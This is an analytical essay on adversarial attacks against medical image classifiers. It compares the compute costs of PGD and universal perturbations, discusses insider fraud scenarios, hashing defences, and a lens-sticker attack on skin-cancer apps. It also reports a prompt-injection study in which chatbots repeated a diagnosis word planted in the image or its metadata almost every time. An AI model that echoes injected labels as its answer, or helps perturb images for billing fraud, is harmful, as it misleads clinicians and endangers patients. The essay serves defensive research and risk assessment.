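The limits of 105,000 and 27,000 probably overstate the number of gradients, because the algorithm skips images whose labels have already changed. If it skipped none in the first pass and 80% in each later pass, the totals would fall to 26,600 for skin images and 6,840 for X-rays. By default, the toolbox also ends the search once 80% of labels have changed, which could happen after a single pass. Hirano and colleagues mention only the limit on iterations.

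On the other hand, counting only gradients leaves out the forward runs that the universal method uses to check labels. For each image in each pass, the network runs forward once before the FGSM step, once after it, and once more to measure the fooling rate. A gradient takes about as much computation as two forward runs. With these checks added, the example with 80% skipped takes as much computation as 20-step PGD on about 7,200 skin images or 1,900 X-rays. The two corrections roughly cancel, so the break-even point stays in the thousands.

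Attacking one image takes far less computation than training the classifier. Hirano and colleagues trained for 50 epochs, which required at least 350,000 gradients for the skin network. A 20-step attack on one image uses less than 1/17,000 as many. Anyone with enough computing power to fine-tune such a classifier therefore has enough to attack it.

Ma and colleagues ran four attacks on a test set of 8,383 chest X-rays. Together the attacks took 81 gradients per image, or about 679,000 for each perturbation budget. Training the classifier for 300 epochs on 53,219 X-rays had taken about 16 million gradients, so running all four attacks at one budget added only about 4%.

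The 2021 article also uses the phrase "high computational costs" for adversarial retraining, where it fits much better. Five rounds of retraining with eleven universal perturbations each require 55 perturbations, or up to 5.8 million gradient computations for the skin classifier. That is enough for nearly 290,000 PGD attacks of 20 steps each.

### From gradients to seconds

Inception V3 performs about 6 billion multiplications and as many additions to classify one image. Computing the gradient for the pixels takes about as many operations again, since the attacker does not need the gradient for the weights. Each gradient therefore takes about 24 billion operations, including the classification, and 20 gradients take about 480 billion.

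A GPU, the type of processor that usually runs neural networks, might sustain 10 trillion operations per second on this work. This is an assumption rather than a measurement, but it is well below the peak speed of current data-centre models. At that speed:

- a 20-step PGD attack on one image takes about 0.05 seconds
- 105,000 gradients for a universal skin perturbation take about 4 minutes, or up to 10 with the label checks
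- 27,000 gradients for a universal X-ray perturbation take about 1 minute, or up to 3 with the label checks

A single image does not use a GPU's full capacity, so the first figure is probably too low. If the GPU ran at a tenth of the assumed speed, the attack would take half a second. A laptop processor that performs 100 billion operations per second would need about five seconds.

These estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion for PGD. At the assumed GPU speed, an attacker would need about 48 seconds of computing for a hospital's 1,000 daily X-rays, or eight minutes at a tenth of that speed.

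### Attacks that really are slow

Some per-image attacks do take more computation than a universal one. The full $L_2$ version of Carlini-Wagner can use 200,000 gradients on one image, nearly twice the limit for the universal skin perturbation. On the assumptions above, that takes about eight minutes. But much of this computation goes into finding the smallest possible change, which an attacker rarely needs. The $L_\infty$ version that Ma and colleagues used took 20 steps and was about as successful as PGD.

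Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues found that local search took longer than their other methods, though they don't report the times. Local search also did much less damage than their gradient attacks.

*A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* describes PGD as slower than FGSM, which follows from the number of steps, and singles out the distributionally adversarial attack as especially slow. This attack perturbs a batch of images together. The update for each image includes the gradients of the others, weighted by how similar the images are:

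$$G(x^i) = \nabla_{x^i} J(x^i) + \frac{c}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\left[K(x^i,x^j)\,\nabla_{x^j} J(x^j) + \nabla_{x^j} K(x^i,x^j)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the loss, $M$ is the number of images in the batch, $c$ is a constant, and $K$ is a kernel, a function that measures similarity. Each step compares every image with every image in the batch, including itself, so a batch of 32 needs 1,024 comparisons per step.

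The distributional attack's extra computation gained almost nothing when the attacker had the DenseNet-121 model. The attack lowered the model's AUROC to 0.0267, compared with 0.0270 for PGD. It helped more when the attacker used three surrogate models to attack an unseen Inception V3, lowering that model's AUROC to 0.232, compared with 0.351 for PGD. Rao and colleagues also found that too many iterations can make attacks less effective.

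Attacks that query the classifier instead of computing gradients are also slow, even in their universal versions. With the limits in Koga and Takemoto's search, the universal version would use fewer queries than per-image attacks only after 1,000 images.

### The price in perturbation size

A universal perturbation has to work on many images, so it generally has to be larger than a per-image one. In the earlier two-pixel example, it was more than four times as large.

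The difference seems to be bigger in real classifiers. The $L_\infty$ universal perturbations, limited to about 10 brightness levels, changed 90.0% of Inception V3's answers on skin images and 79.8% on X-rays. Ma and colleagues used PGD to bring accuracy below 1% with perturbations of only half a level to one level, depending on the pixel scale. On these figures, the universal perturbations were roughly 10 to 20 times larger but less effective.

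That ratio is only a rough guide. Ma and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 networks with two classes, while the skin classifier of Hirano and colleagues was an Inception V3 with seven. The X-ray classifier diagnosed pneumothorax in Ma's study and pneumonia in Hirano's. The 4% figure was also one of several sizes that Hirano and colleagues tried, not the smallest that would have worked on any given image.

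A closer comparison uses the Kermany X-rays and ResNet-50 for both methods. Rodriguez and colleagues reduced their network's accuracy to 0.83% using PGD with a perturbation limit of presumably one brightness level. Hirano and colleagues changed 73.0% of their network's predictions using a universal perturbation of 10 levels. However, one group trained its network from scratch and the other started from ImageNet weights.

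Some classifiers are vulnerable to smaller universal perturbations. The COVID-19 study tested two networks with perturbations of 1% of the average image's largest value, or about 2.4 brightness levels, and the networks misclassified 64.9% and 77.1% of test images. At 4.7 levels, the error rates were 87.4% and 85.7%, mostly because the networks labelled nearly everything COVID-19. The extra size a universal perturbation needs therefore depends heavily on the classifier, and a factor of 10 to 20 is not a general rule.

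### What a universal perturbation saves

Applying an existing universal perturbation takes almost no computation. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, and the attacker adds one stored number to each. PGD, by contrast, repeats its 480 billion operations for every new image. For someone altering tens of thousands of images, the universal perturbation saves minutes or hours of computing, but the per-image attack is still practical without that saving.

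A universal perturbation saves computation, but more importantly, it works on images the attacker has never seen. PGD cannot start until the attacker has the image it will alter, however fast the computer.

An attacker may be able to work without medical images, using only everyday photographs and the classifier's weights. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* used 100,000 such photographs in a single pass, so each perturbation took at most 100,000 gradients, plus repeated runs to choose good settings. The computation was about the same as for 5,000 PGD attacks. With a norm 4% of the average image's, the perturbations changed about 80% of Inception V3's answers on skin images and about 50% on chest X-rays.

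## What an attacker would need in a clinic

Computing a perturbation for one image takes seconds, even on a laptop, so the practical obstacles lie elsewhere. To change a real diagnosis with a per-image attack, someone must:

- have the image before the classifier does
- replace the file that the classifier will read
- have the classifier's weights, or a surrogate similar enough for the perturbation to transfer
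- gain enough from a wrong diagnosis to justify the effort and the risk

An outsider would have to break into a hospital's computers to meet the first two conditions. A dermatologist who photographs a mole and uploads the picture meets them during ordinary work. Most of the attackers that Finlayson and colleagues describe are insiders like this.

### Who would gain

The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on healthcare in 2016, and by one estimate medical fraud cost up to $272 billion in 2011. American dermatologists earn money for each procedure. A dermatologist in Florida received a 22-year prison sentence after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations.

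Finlayson and colleagues imagine an insurer that tries to stop such fraud by having a classifier confirm, from a dermoscopy image, that surgery is necessary. A dishonest dermatologist could then perturb each image so that the classifier answers "malignant", and the insurer would pay. Their other scenarios have a similar structure:

| Attacker | Images altered | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital or clinic | Chest X-rays | A positive result justifies a scan, biopsy or operation |
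| Company testing a cancer drug | Chest scans | The drug seems to have worked |
| Insurer | Retinal images with mild signs of disease | Fewer patients qualify for surgery |

A drug company may have the most to gain from an attack, since a cancer drug can bring in over a billion dollars within a few years of approval. But it would have to change a measurement of tumour size, which is a different task from the classification in the experiments.

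Some attackers might mean well. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose patient badly needs an opioid painkiller that an insurer's algorithm would refuse. The doctor could get the algorithm to approve it by typing certain codes or phrases into the patient's record.

All these scenarios require an organisation to let software make or strongly influence the decision. There were signs of this by 2019. The US Food and Drug Administration had allowed the sale of a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician's input, and insurers were beginning to ask for images to prove that claims were valid. But neither article names an insurer that required a skin or chest classifier's approval before paying.

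### Is medicine unusually exposed?

Finlayson and colleagues argue that medicine is especially vulnerable, partly because its images are so standardised. A sticker meant to mislead a self-driving car has to work from many angles and in changing light, while clinics take chest X-rays in set positions with set exposures. Standardisation hardly matters for a per-image attack, because the attacker alters the exact file that the classifier will read. It is more useful to someone who tampers with the camera or the skin. It may also help defenders, who could design protections for one kind of image.

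The reliance on a few network designs is a stronger argument. Finlayson and colleagues expect most developers to make their designs public because medical software has to pass peer review and official approval. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe a model in enough detail for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent one. However, submitting this description to the agency does not make it public. An attacker who knows only the design still lacks the weights and the training images, and attacks transfer less well without them.

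An attacker could make up for this by querying the classifier, but an insurer would probably notice if a clinic submitted hundreds of claims for the same mole.

Doctors sometimes disagree when diagnosing moles and pneumonia, which makes attacks on either classifier somewhat harder to detect. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that human review would almost never detect an attack limited to borderline cases.

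But that limit also reduces the profit. Borderline cases may not need a computed perturbation, because the dermatologist could take several photographs and submit the one most likely to be approved. In their 2019 article, Finlayson and colleagues call rotating an image an ethical grey zone, because a dermatologist could hold the camera at any angle.

Hospitals also replace software slowly, so a known weakness can last for years. In 2013, most US hospitals still used a system of diagnostic codes from 1978, although a revision had come out in 1990. This example applies to software that each hospital installs separately, but an insurer that runs one classifier centrally could replace it for every clinic at once.

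### Simpler fraud and human reviewers

A dermatologist who wants a "malignant" result could send a picture of another patient's melanoma instead of perturbing the patient's own image. Finlayson and colleagues argue that skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as distinctive as fingerprints. An insurer's software could catch the substitution by comparing each new image with earlier ones of the same patient, or by searching for images already used in another claim. A faintly perturbed image of the right patient would pass both checks because it keeps the identifying details.

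According to the 2019 article, fraudsters would start by submitting pictures of other patients' moles and turn to perturbations only after insurers began checking identities. Even then, swapping images might sometimes work, because a patient with a new mole may have no earlier picture of it, and a clinic could avoid duplicates by using each borrowed melanoma image only once.

Neither trick changes the mole itself. Surgeons normally send removed moles to a pathologist, so a clinic whose "malignant" moles kept turning out to be benign would look suspicious regardless of the classifier's output. These checks would make the fraud hard to repeat thousands of times, though they would not save the first patients from unnecessary surgery. Chest X-rays offer less protection of this kind, because if the fraudster's aim is to bill for a follow-up scan, a normal result comes after the scan has been done.

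An honest doctor who looks at the lesion may catch tampering by an outsider, but if the doctor is the attacker, the insurer needs its own reader to check the image.

Insurers process billions of claims each year and could have people check only a small share of them. That may be enough to catch large-scale fraud. If reviewers checked a random 1% of all claims, they would see about 30 of every 3,000 fraudulent ones, and plainly benign moles among those would stand out.

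### A hash stored when the image is taken

Finlayson and colleagues propose a defence that works however the attacker computed the perturbation:

1. The camera or X-ray machine records the image and immediately computes a hash, a short string of characters derived from the file.
2. It stores the hash where nobody who handles the image can change it.
3. Before the classifier runs, software computes the hash of the file it has received.
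4. If the two hashes differ, the file has changed since capture.

A toy hash could multiply each pixel by its position and add the results. For the pixels 120, 64 and 200, this gives 120 + 128 + 600 = 848. Raising the first pixel by one level gives 849, which reveals the change. An attacker could avoid detection by raising the first pixel by 2 and lowering the second by 1, which keeps the sum at 848. Cryptographers design real hash functions to make such compensating changes impractical to find.

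The hash check detects a change of one brightness level in a single pixel as easily as it detects painting over the whole lesion. A per-image attack is especially vulnerable to it because the attack cannot begin until the image and its hash exist.

The difficulties with hashing are mostly organisational. Compressing, cropping or converting an image also changes its hash, so a hospital would have to keep the original file or record every approved change. Finlayson and colleagues note that the scheme needs computer systems that can store the hashes securely. In the United States, hundreds of companies supply electronic health records, and in 2018 they had no universally shared way to verify that a message was intact. Alternatively, an independent third party could analyse the raw images, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer would handle the files.

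A clinic might still display an altered image on a screen and photograph it with the approved camera, which would give the new file a valid hash. But the camera's blur and noise could destroy a faint perturbation, so the attacker would probably need a stronger one.

### Changes made before capture

A hash can reveal changes made to the file after capture, but not anything that was already on the skin or the lens. Clinicians place rulers beside lesions that worry them, so classifiers can learn to associate rulers with cancer (*CAMEO*, 2026). A clinic that wanted more "malignant" results could put a ruler beside every mole. It would not need to compute anything or alter a file, and it would have an innocent explanation for the rulers. The effect would depend on how strongly the classifier had learned the association.

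Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable*, tested a physical attack on three apps already on sale or free to download. They trained eleven surrogate networks on ISIC images and used each to design a pattern of 25 translucent coloured dots. They adjusted the position and colour of every dot to raise the surrogate's loss over many images, which made the attack universal.

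In digital tests, the pattern from the best surrogate, a ResNet-18, made the other networks misclassify 83.5% of images on average. Random dots produced error rates of 15% to 25%, about the same as with no dots.

The researchers then printed the patterns on transparent film with an ordinary inkjet printer and stuck them over a tablet's camera lens. They pointed the tablet at ISIC images on a monitor about 15 cm away. The table gives the share of images each app misclassified with the ResNet-18 pattern on the lens.

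| App | Melanoma, no sticker | Melanoma, sticker | Ordinary mole, no sticker | Ordinary mole, sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33% | 83% | 8% | 6% |
| SkiniveMD | 60% | 85% | 25% | 25% |
| Blemish Types | 15% | 60% | 15% | 10% |

The DermoApp test used 100 melanomas and 50 moles, but the tests of the other two apps used 20 of each. SkiniveMD recognised just eight melanomas without the sticker, and the sticker made it miss seven of them. For DermoApp and the third app, the researchers tried an image up to three times and generally counted it as misclassified if any attempt failed, which raises the error rates.

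The app results also lack a comparison with a blank or random-dot sticker, so it is unclear how many of the errors came from the optimised pattern and how many from the tinted film over the lens. The film may have mattered a lot. In the digital tests, the pattern designed on MobileNetV3 produced error rates of only 29% to 50% on other networks. On the apps, it produced error rates of 73%, 70% and 60% for melanomas, not far from those of the ResNet-18 pattern.

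The attacker in this experiment did not need to see the image in advance, alter a file or have the apps' weights. But the sticker is poorly suited to billing fraud, because it made the apps miss melanomas, whereas a clinic selling surgery would want ordinary moles to look malignant. Oda and Takemoto suggest that poorer patients might use it to avoid an expensive specialist, but patients can usually decline to see one without it. The two researchers also mention sabotage by a rival developer, who would have to get stickers onto other people's phones.

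### One misleading word

Chatbots that accept images can be misled with much less effort. *AI in Dermato-Oncology*, the study that put the wrong diagnosis in the corner of 52 dermoscopic images, also hid it in the file's metadata, the text stored alongside the pixels. Planting text to steer a model's answer is called prompt injection. The experimenters used the chatbots' ordinary websites in April 2026 and submitted each image three times under each condition. The table shows the accuracies.

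| Model | Unaltered | Word in image | Word in metadata | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.3% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The models were only slightly better than guessing before the attack, and Gemini missed 22 of the 26 melanomas, so they had little diagnostic skill to lose. The drop to zero shows that the models repeated the planted word almost every time, even when it was only in the metadata and the picture was unchanged.

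The experimenters describe their design, in which each word contradicts a known diagnosis, as a worst case. But a clinic that always wanted "malignant" could add the same word to every file, without needing a surrogate model, gradients or repeated queries.

Common ways of checking an answer would not have revealed the attack. The models' stated confidence stayed about the same or rose. Asking again was misleading, because under attack the models gave the same wrong answer all three times in 98% to 100% of cases. Their answers on unaltered images were less consistent. Their descriptions of other details, such as the lesion's location, hardly changed under attack.

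This weakness does not carry over directly to the convolutional networks in the earlier experiments, which receive only pixels, not metadata, and have not learned what the word "benign" means. A chatbot's reliance on the label is somewhat reasonable, since text attached to a medical image is usually meant to inform the reader. But it could also cause accidental errors, for example if a screenshot from a teaching file still contains an old diagnosis.

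Stripping the metadata and searching the image for text should block this particular attack. The experimenters recommend both defenses but did not test them. A hash of the whole file would detect a change made to the metadata or the image after capture, but a hash of the pixels alone would miss a change to the metadata.

### Known attacks and official guidance

Nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in healthcare when Finlayson and colleagues published their 2019 article. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre whose members helped write the article, said that adversarial examples had not had a significant impact outside research. None of the later studies discussed above documents a malicious attack on a diagnostic system in use, since the lens stickers and planted words were researchers' own tests.

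This is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. A successful one would leave an image that looks normal, and without a stored hash or an original copy, investigators would have nothing to compare it with.

Milder manipulation of insurers' software is common. The 2019 article cites a medical society's website that advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers would probably refuse to pay. The website recommended billing for the component diseases instead, such as high blood pressure. Every billing code would be accurate, but the doctor would choose the combination to influence the insurer's decision.

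The current general guidance in the United States is the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which covers device design, labelling and the documents that manufacturers should submit before sale. It recommends that manufacturers manage security from a product's design to its retirement, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* reports that the guidance does not require specific technical measures, so manufacturers do not have to use image hashing or adversarial training.

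The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance deals specifically with AI devices. The law firm Hunton's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices* lists data poisoning (planting harmful training data) and model theft among the threats. Blue Goat Cyber, a security company, adds that manufacturers should now expect to address prompt injection and evasion, the usual security term for adversarial attacks on a finished model. But the draft was still not final in late October 2026, and its proposals were not requirements. The FDA had put the final version on the lower-priority list of its fiscal year 2026 agenda.

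*FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, explains that US law requires makers of certain connected devices to address authenticity and integrity. Hashing each image when it is captured would serve both aims. Finlayson and colleagues suggest adding such measures to the existing US rules for hospital laboratories. They oppose delaying the use of classifiers until the classifiers can resist attacks, because the delay might harm more patients than it protected.

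The FDA's guidance is for manufacturers of medical devices, so it may not cover some of the cases above. The general-purpose chatbots in the one-word study are not certified as clinical tools, and an insurer's in-house classifier may not count as a medical device. Security measures that keep outsiders away from the files would also do little to stop a dermatologist who is authorised to access them.
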